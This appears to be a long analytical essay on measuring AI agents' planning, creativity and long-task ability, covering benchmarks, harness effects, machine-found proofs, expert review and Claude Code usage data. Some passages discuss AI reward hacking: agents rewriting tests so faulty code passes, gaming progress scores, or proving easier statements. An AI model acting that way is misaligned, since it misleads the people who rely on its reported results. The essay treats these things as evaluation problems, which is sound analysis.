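Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. This is plausible, since a long run gives an agent more to forget and more later steps that a bad early decision can spoil. But their main chart breaks failures down by setting, not task length. It puts 72.5% of failures in a group that includes planning errors along with environment, instruction and accumulated errors, and 27.5% in a group of memory limitations, forgetting and false assumptions. These totals don't show whether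 either group grows with task length. The chart's caption also describes over 3,100 failed runs, while the text gives that number as the total for all runs, including successful ones.

The published examples show how hard it is to identify a single cause for a failure. In one run, a web agent reads that a cancelled order came to $365.42, then leaves the page for the video games section without reporting the total, and continues until it reaches the 60-step limit. Wang and colleagues label this an accumulation of earlier errors. In a very similar run, with the same order and detour, the agent goes back to look up the total again, and they say it behaves as if it did not know the total. Both descriptions fit, but neither explains why the agent went to the video games section.

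In another run, an agent is counting errors in log files when it suddenly counts the files in /etc, an unrelated system folder. Wang and colleagues interpret this as gradual drift from the goal. But agents in two other published runs switch to the same folder just as abruptly, which suggests a shared cause, such as something in the instructions all three agents received.

The labels are therefore useful as a list of things that go wrong, and some categories, such as repeating a failed action, are easy to recognize in a log. They are much weaker evidence of what happened inside the model. Chen and colleagues raise a further concern about methods that score individual steps. Developers increasingly use such scores to train agents as well as test them. If training and testing rest on the same assumptions about what progress looks like, an agent could learn to merely appear to make progress,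 and the test would not detect the difference.

### Whether the credit belongs to the model or the harness

Some of these failures had little to do with the model. In one operating system run, the agent's commands stopped producing any output. The agent sensibly tried listing the folder, then checking which folder it was in, then printing the word "test", and got nothing back each time. The connection to the computer had probably broken. In another run, a web agent requested one address and the software sent it to a different one that did not load. The agent contributed to this failure by repeating the request twice without noticing that it was useless.

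Successes raise the same problem, since much of what a harness does helps an agent get through a long task. In the HORIZON database tests, for example, separate components choose the relevant tables, break the question into parts, and run and repair the query. Those that break up the question and repair the query do some of what people would call planning and recovery. They still rely on a model's output, so the programmers who designed the sequence do not deserve all the credit.

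Chen and colleagues describe measuring how much of an agent's performance comes from the model and how much from the harness as one of the field's most consequential open problems. Their survey repeatedly found that the harness often limited how long a task an agent could complete, and that the same model completed measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A harness can even let a model with a short context window work through a long task by condensing earlier text.

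The compounding formula shows why there may be no single correct division. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and an older model makes errors on 2% of steps and a newer one on 1%. One harness has no checks, and the other catches 90% of errors.

| | No checks | Nine errors in ten caught |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 13% | 82% |
| Newer model | 37% | 90% |

Together, the two improvements raise success from 13% to 90%. If the developer changes the model first, the new model adds 23 percentage points and the harness adds 54. If the harness comes first, it adds 69 points and the new model adds 9. Each improvement adds less once the other is in place, so how much credit each gets depends on the order. Real agents are even harder to analyse, because a harness that runs tests helps correct errors only if the model can interpret the results and work out what to fix.

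Published results often cover each model in only one harness, rather than every model in every harness. METR chooses a harness it considers suitable for each new model, such as its own research software or a commercial product like Claude Code or Codex. This is a sensible way to find out what the best available agent can do, but it means that the growth in time horizons reflects changes in both models and harnesses.

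The same gap weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that developers should improve planning and memory methods because better models alone are unlikely to solve the problem. They compared two models from a similar period, but did not test either in a better harness or add a much stronger model. Their results show that agents of that generation broke down on longer tasks, but either change might have fixed this.

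Whether success comes from the model or the harness matters little to someone who wants a particular job done, but it matters more when an agent moves to unfamiliar work. A harness that catches programming errors by running tests cannot do the same for a negotiation or a research plan, because no such tests exist. In the example above, removing the checks would cut the newer model's success rate from 90% to 37%.

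## Problems for which no method is given

Most of the tasks discussed so far resemble work that people have done and written about many times. A model that has read thousands of bug fixes can draw on them when it fixes another bug. When nobody has shown a model how to solve a problem, routine is less likely to explain its success, and people are quicker to call the solution creative.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, calls an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. It may be new in history or only to the mind that had it. In *The Creative Mind* she distinguishes three ways of reaching such an idea. Combination puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as a poetic image does. Exploration searches a space of possibilities defined by existing rules, as a composer does when writing another fugue. Transformation changes the rules to allow ideas that the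 old rules excluded. Arnold Schoenberg did this when he stopped writing music in a key.

Planning can help an agent solve problems for which no method is given, but so can luck and a large number of attempts. A new solution is good evidence of planning only if luck and brute force are unlikely explanations.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small computer games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can learn what its keys or clicks do only by trying them. According to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), the player also has to discover which object it controls and what counts as winning. Later levels recombine what earlier ones introduced. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that only the organizers run, and 55 that they reserve for a competition.

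The score depends on how few actions the player uses. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, bases each level's score on the square of the player's efficiency:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Here h is the number of actions a typical successful human player took, and a is the number the agent took. If people need 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. An agent could finish every level by trial and error and still score almost zero. An early preview of the benchmark penalized extra actions less. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the preview ranked agents by levels completed, used the action count only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps per game.

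Neither system penalizes thinking. *Memento 3* (2026) points out that an agent can build a model of the game, run it and replay old moves without adding to its action count. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game an agent needs, not how much computing it uses.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the semi-private games, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses long conversations.

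| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter suggests that it gives hints about the games, so most of the gap probably comes from what the model could retain between requests. The effort setting hardly mattered with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

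Many reports, including TNW's, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW later explained that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large rise. OpenAI had already found in July that memory mattered. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Sol solves all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard got past the first.

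Later competition scores are much lower because entries run without network access and can't call a commercial model. In November, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reported 16.53 on the hidden competition games. That score is for a small self-contained system and isn't evidence about Astra's score.

### Evidence of planning in the games

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This left little room for trying things at random. It also listed moves in advance in its notes. In one game, it used its own shorthand to write down which coloured mechanisms to extend and retract, and in what order.

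The clearest evidence comes from a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and for the guards' patrols. It wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. This is very close to the textbook description of planning as prediction plus search. A program did the searching, as in the PDDL tests with a conventional planner, but here Astra had written the program. ARC Prize cautions that its human testers had no such tools.

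Low scores on these games are harder to interpret. In one game described in *DiG-bench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro beat seven of the eight levels when given the rules and only two without them. This is a single game, but it suggests that the model could plan much better than its unaided score implied, and that discovering the rules was the main obstacle. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* places the difficulty earlier, in perceiving what the grid shows, in which case a model may score poorly because it misreads the board, however well it can plan.

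The high scores are also limited as evidence, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and somebody designed each one to have a solution. In Boden's terms, Astra explored spaces that were new to it but not to their designers. The 99.9% run also cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

### Unsolved problems on a fixed budget

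An unsolved mathematical problem has no designer who knows the answer. AI companies have announced many successes on such problems, but the mathematician Terence Tao has complained that they rarely announce the failures. They also often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance, and it can be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, September 2026) introduces a benchmark that addresses most of these complaints. It consists of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularized and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. Each had to be hard enough that a person who solved it would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72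 hours, no internet access and no human help.

The model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A separate program checks the submission and requires the exact original statement, which rules out the most obvious kinds of reward hacking, such as proving something easier or altering a definition.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra make further attempts, often with more money, and it solved three more.

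| Problem number and subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: number sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: infinite graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
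| 571: how many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 for each of the five solutions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes AI breakthroughs of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon".

Publishing the failures makes the successes much easier to interpret. If Epoch had published only the proof of problem 548, readers couldn't have known that two other attempts at it had failed. Astra solved two of the problems every time, while all 172 attempts at 56 others failed. If every attempt had instead had an independent 3% chance of success, 30 attempts at one problem would have given a 60% chance of solving it. But most of the unsolved problems were probably well beyond Astra at these budgets,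 and retrying helped with only a few.

On a first look at the repeated successes, Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among the four proofs of problem 126, and three among the six disproofs of problem 74. A model reciting a forgotten solution would be more likely to give the same argument each time.

These scores may underestimate mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be harder than finding it. An OpenAI model's 18-page disproof of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, took 1.2 million lines of Lean code to formalize, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, counting solutions from any source, and many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release.

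### What was new in one of the proofs

Problem 548 is simple enough to show where the new idea is. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of the pairs. A tree is a connected graph with no loops. The problem is a 1962 conjecture by Erdős and Vera Sós that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges must contain every tree with k vertices.

The only tree with three vertices is a path of two edges. On four vertices, the conjecture puts the threshold at two edges. Two edges can be placed so that they share no vertex, but a third must share a vertex with one of them, which makes the path. Mathematicians could easily prove that twice as many edges as the conjecture requires are always enough. They had also proved the full conjecture for many special kinds of tree, but nobody had proved it for all trees.

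Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. For each of the n! possible orders of the vertices, v₁ to vₙ, Astra marks every vertex that shares an edge with v₁, then adds up the marks across all the orders. Each vertex comes first in (n − 1)! orders, and each of those orders adds one mark for every edge at that vertex. Every edge has two ends, so if the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!.

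The other count sets an upper limit on the same total. For any tree T with k vertices:

2m(n − 1)! ≤ C(T) + (k − 2)n!

C(T) is the number of cases, over all orders and stopping points, in which the vertices from v₁ up to the stopping point contain a copy of T rooted at v₁. If the graph contains no copy of T, C(T) is zero, and dividing the inequality by (n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than that must therefore contain the tree. With four vertices and three edges, the left side of the inequality is 36 and (k − 2)n! is 24, so C(T) is at least 12 and the graph must contain the path.

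The upper limit is easy to see if T is a star, with one central vertex joined to k − 1 others. In any order, the first k − 2 neighbours of v₁ come too early to complete the star, but each later neighbour either completes it or comes after it is complete. At most k − 2 marks per order therefore fall outside C(T). Other trees are harder because most of their vertices aren't next to the root, and Astra's proof handles them by induction, the standard method of extending a result from smaller cases to larger ones.

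The proof uses two familiar techniques, induction and counting one quantity in two ways. The decisive step is choosing to count marks over all orders, which gives a limit that holds for every tree and is exactly as tight as the proof needs. Bloom calls the proof "surprisingly short and elegant", but mathematicians have not had time to digest it and may yet find a precedent for the decisive step. At present it looks like combination in Boden's sense, because it puts known tools together in a way that nobody had in 64 years and doesn't change the rules of the subject.

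Bloom did more of the conceptual work on problem 1. Astra had built its counterexample from matrices, and while trying to understand it, Bloom restated it in terms of lattices, which he found more natural.

### Hundreds of results, partly checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The ratio of roughly one group for every eleven problems is not a success rate, because OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results, and some of the published ones were wrong.

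About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People have to check the others by reading them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI revised another 14, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without Lean proofs.

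A Lean proof shows that a statement follows from the axioms, but it can't show that the statement is new or important, or that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge later found that the Lean proof and the paper did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, in which case Lean has verified the result but not the paper's explanation of it.

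The results OpenAI announced on 26 October are at an earlier stage. OpenAI released its model's proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about rotating a needle in as little space as possible, and its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about the limits of fast algorithms, so that experts could begin studying them. It has withheld a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, while a committee of five physicists examines it. Nobody outside the committee can yet treat the withheld proof as evidence of what the model can do.

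OpenAI has disclosed its costs and failures unevenly. It announced ten earlier results in August, and in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes it as putting the total cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000. Willison (2026) read this as under $2,000 for each problem and observed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent similar amounts on without success. In October OpenAI gave the number of problems, but Sutherland wants it to identify the thousands that the model failed to solve.

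People who select the problems also do part of the research. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark tests solving problems, not finding them, and cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statement of a crucial lemma than to prove it. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of its own questions, because the questions were so specialized or ran against expert opinion. If they are right, the model did more of the research than the proofs alone show. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

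### When the credit is uncertain

Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover a new enzyme system, and a laboratory replies that it had been studying the system for years and had shared its findings with the model.

If the laboratory is right, part of the discovery may have been in the text the model received. The model could still have added the inference that mattered, or it could have mostly restated what the researchers told it. Studying the enzymes can't show which happened, because they would be the same either way. A dated record of what the researchers wrote and what the model replied would be much more useful.

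Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is disputed, and Lean can't help settle that either. Infobae reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

### Surprise without foresight

A surprising solution may show only that the observer had not thought of it. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. These programs randomly change a population of candidates, keep the ones that score best and repeat the process, without any candidate predicting anything or representing a goal.

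One researcher rewarded simulated creatures for moving fast, expecting them to evolve legs or a way of slithering. Instead, they evolved into tall towers that fell over. In another case, programs played noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, and one of them won with a tactic most people would call cunning in a human player. It made moves extremely far away, which caused its opponents to run out of memory and crash as they tried to represent the enlarged board.

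An agent that rewrites a test so that its faulty code passes can look cunning in the same way. It may have worked out the consequences beforehand, or it may be repeating a trick it found by chance in training, where developers reinforce whichever of its many attempts score well. A tester could change the scoring so that the trick no longer works and, as in the lever experiments with animals, see whether the agent still tries it.

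The number of tries is another clue to how a problem was solved. Evolution needs a great many tries because each candidate must be scored to find out how good it is. ARC-AGI-3 counts every action, so Astra's low totals are good evidence that it predicted the results of many moves instead of testing them all in the game. Some of its skill could still come from training on similar games.

The Erdős benchmark has no such count. A single "attempt" can last 72 hours and include any number of failed proofs, which the agent can test on its own copy of Lean. An automatic checker makes this search much easier, since the agent loses only time and money on a wrong answer. Random text would practically never produce a valid proof, so the model must have been guiding its search. But it could have done so by working through known techniques until one succeeded, which requires much less foresight than seeing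 from the start that counting over all orders would work. Epoch AI has published transcripts of some attempts, and counting the dead ends before the decisive step would help show which of these the model did.

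## Finished work judged by human experts

A program can check a proof or a game score but not whether a report would satisfy the client who ordered it, so tests with automatic scoring tend to leave such work out. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring restricts the form a solution can take, which makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. Naam calls this a selection bias toward cut-and-dried tasks.

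Human experts can judge whether finished work is good enough to use, including whether it meets requirements nobody wrote down, such as clear prose, a fit with the rest of a project, or a result worth having. To meet these requirements, an agent has to work out what somebody else will need from the finished product and make its earlier choices accordingly. But experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree.

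### Code that passes its tests

In software, researchers can compare automatic test results directly with expert judgment by having a maintainer, who decides what enters a project, review the same code. In 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found none of it ready to merge as it stood. Common faults included inadequate test coverage, missing documentation and poor formatting.

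METR later looked at SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems that is scored by running each project's tests. It found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that passed. Some of the rejected code may have been correct, since a maintainer may want only a clearer comment or another test, which an agent might supply if it received this feedback. Maintainers also reject some code written by people, so the agents' rejection rate should be compared with the rate for human work.

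Even so, if maintainers rejected half of an agent's passing solutions at every task length, its rate of acceptable work could never exceed 50%, and its 50% time horizon would shrink to almost nothing. The real effect is probably smaller, because maintainers have less to object to in a short fix.

Agents can also produce usable work that isn't very original. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already improved 78 times. Each run had a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. The project's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be integrated, but that many weren't very original, though he praised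 one low-level optimization by GPT-5.5.

### Professional documents and freelance projects

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's test of professional work, built from tasks in 44 occupations and supplied by people with an average of 14 years' experience. For each task, a professional in the same field compares a model's finished document, spreadsheet or presentation with a human expert's, without being told which is which. In October 2025, the best model won or tied just under half of these comparisons, and Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the leading models were approaching experts in quality.

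That same month, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published *Remote Labor Index*, a test based on paid freelance projects. An agent passed a project if a reasonable client would accept its work as the commissioned job. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects.

The two groups tested models of the same generation, so the gap comes mostly from differences between the tests. Many of the freelance projects involve design, animation, audio or architecture, where an agent may be unable to properly inspect the files it has to produce. The freelance projects are also larger, taking people about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven for the GDPval tasks.

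A client also accepts or rejects the project as a whole. If a job has ten parts that must all be right, an agent that gets each part right 70% of the time completes only 2.8% of such jobs, assuming failures are independent. In GDPval, by contrast, an agent's document with a weak section can still beat a human's document that has a worse fault elsewhere.

Neither percentage measures the share of a job an agent could take over. Somebody has already decided what each GDPval task requires and gathered the material for it, which can be a large part of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did better when they received more context, so the scores partly reflect the work of whoever writes the brief. Their estimates of savings in time and money also assume human oversight. Both scores come from models more than a year old, so they are better evidence of how much the choice of test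 matters than of what current agents can do.

### Research questions with no answer key

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the findings. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would any submission. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the answers in detail.

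One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent in both runs was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had six days, $3,000 for model usage, compute credits, and open web access. It could delegate work to copies of itself and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

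The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Data-shift paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their coauthors beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop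 of unresolvable errors. The same group gave the papers a median 30% chance of a weak accept or better.

The agents had trouble directing the research. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. The agent on the personas question had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent concluded from a few failed candidates that no useful signal existed inside the model. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed its paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

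Both agents had evidence that their papers were falling short. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer they ran never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. More than half of the budget for using the model was unspent at the end. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which by itself would have led NeurIPS to reject them without review.

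In both runs, the agent adjusted its steps without reconsidering its approach. When a repeat of the data-shift experiment seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. In the other run, a fairer comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's main claim, and the agent dropped it. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents noticed surprises and reacted honestly, which would look like competent planning in a short stretch of the log. But after the first ten hours, neither agent fundamentally changed how it was trying to produce a publishable paper.

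It's less clear which ability the agents lacked. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether it was creativity, good judgment or the ability to revise an early belief.

### What two rejected papers can show

Two rejections are very little evidence about how often the agents fail. An agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still have a 25% chance of failing twice. The rejections also don't by themselves distinguish the agents from human researchers, because at a conference that accepted a quarter of its submissions, two papers picked at random would both be rejected 56% of the time.

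The low scores and the logs are stronger evidence, because the papers fell well short and the same mistakes appear in the logs of both runs. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all of those mistakes again. A fault specific to OpenClaw or Claude is therefore an unlikely explanation.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that current frontier models can't solve open-ended AI research questions that take weeks, but two questions are too few to support a claim that broad. Both required empirical work at the level of a top conference, and agents might do much better on incremental questions that need less creativity. It is also unknown how much AI progress depends on open-ended research rather than steady improvement on a measurable target. The results show that agents in mid-2026 could carry out days of technical work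 but lacked the judgement to make it worthwhile. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also answers no, based on early evidence from InnovationEval, a separate Epoch AI test.

### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included work judged by human experts. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the evaluations. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments.

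Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it also quotes METR as calling newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

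The two statements may be compatible. A design could be just good enough to take seriously but still not worth anyone's time to run, or the count of zero could cover mostly older models. Either way, METR's graded wording is more informative, because a count of useful designs stays at zero while the designs steadily improve, then rises quickly once they pass the threshold. "None useful" would therefore not show a year of improvement. But "borderline" means that reasonable judges could disagree. Newsroom America doesn't give the size of the panel, and if it was small, one person's change of mind could change the result from "none" to "some".

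Models performed worse than humans on the philosophical arguments. This task tests the ability to tell a strong argument from a weak one, which the research agents seemed to lack. An agent without it will have trouble knowing when its own work is finished. The result is harder to interpret than a failed software test because philosophical arguments have no answer key. People have to set the standard, and a model can lose marks for holding a defensible minority view. The shortfall would be most meaningful if human judges agreed closely with each other.

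Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects it will remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify tasks. Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the study of the two research papers, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models did worse on open-ended work.

### How far the judges can be trusted

Expert panels can be very inconsistent. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same set of papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the variation in scores was subjective, and that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of accept-or-reject decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run the process again.

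The number of attempts matters most when a company reports only its successes, as often happens with unsolved mathematical problems. Sakana AI disclosed that it had submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system for blind review at a 2025 workshop, and that one scored above the acceptance threshold. A developer could instead submit many papers and mention only those accepted. If each had a 10% chance, twenty submissions would produce at least one acceptance 88% of the time.

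Blind review does avoid another problem. Judges who know an AI produced the work may be harsher on it, or they may be impressed by something they would expect from any student. The authors in the study by Kirgis and colleagues knew the work was AI-produced, and they may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But they did praise the literature reviews, find a few minor results interesting and give one paper 3 out of 4 for originality.

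One of the AI reviewers provides a partial check, because it saw only the finished paper and a review form and listed many of the same faults. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether that reviewer recognizes good work or rejects everything. A better check would mix agents' papers with human papers on the same questions and hide who wrote them. Even that might not fully work, because experts can sometimes recognize a model's style.

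Judges' standards may also shift over time. If they see better work from agents every few months, they may start to expect more, which would make progress look slower than it is. Or they may get used to an agent's habits and stop objecting to them. Both effects could distort METR's comparison between this year's models and last year's unless the same people grade old and new designs together, without knowing which is which. GDPval is less affected because its judges compare each new model's work with a human expert's work on the same task, and the expert's work doesn't change.

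## Records of agents at work

Companies that run agents keep records of the real work people delegate to them. These records cover far more tasks than a panel of experts could grade, including tasks too messy for a benchmark. But users choose what to delegate and can step in at any point, and the companies often have a model judge the results, so statistics drawn from these records can change for many reasons.

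### How long Claude Code runs

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agents in use drew on two sources. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, provides whole sessions, so researchers can follow a piece of work from start to finish. The public API, through which other companies' software calls the model, covers many more kinds of use, but Anthropic can't reliably link one request to the next, so it examined 998,481 API tool calls individually.

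Anthropic measured how long turns last in Claude Code. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people came back from the holidays with tightly defined work in place of hobby projects. Neither explanation involves a change in what the models could do.

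Turn length can also mislead in other ways. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, as does an agent that divides the work among several copies of itself. More ambitious requests make turns longer, and Anthropic measured only the combined effect of all these factors.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned approval off completely in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Someone who approves each step has little need to interrupt, and Anthropic attributes the difference to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every action beforehand.

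This is plausible, but some users may have changed a default setting only because it annoyed them, and experienced users may bring harder tasks that need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions also found the agent useful enough to keep using it, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

On the API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true percentages are probably lower.

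Claude Code also stopped on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). In another 12%, it needed a password or some other form of access. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

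An agent that stops to offer a choice may be planning, since it may have compared where each approach would lead. But Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or badly timed. How often the user's answer changed what Claude did next would be better evidence.

### Whether users hold the models back

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". One of its arguments is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, whereas each new model should have produced a sudden jump if ability had been the only limit.

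The smooth rise suggests that something besides new models was involved. However, users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, so even a sudden improvement could have looked gradual. The chart also shows only how long Claude ran, so a 45-minute run that went wrong counts the same as one that succeeded.

Anthropic's other argument that Claude has unused ability is based on its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged both the difficulty and the success of these sessions. Newer models also came out during those months, so it could equally be that the models improved and people responded by stepping in less, which would not be evidence of unused ability.

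The study contrasts the longest turns, by then about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is Claude's running time and the second is human working time. If Claude worked seven times as fast as a person, it could do about five hours of human work in a 42-minute turn. The clock also restarts whenever Claude asks a question, so a long task may be spread over many turns.

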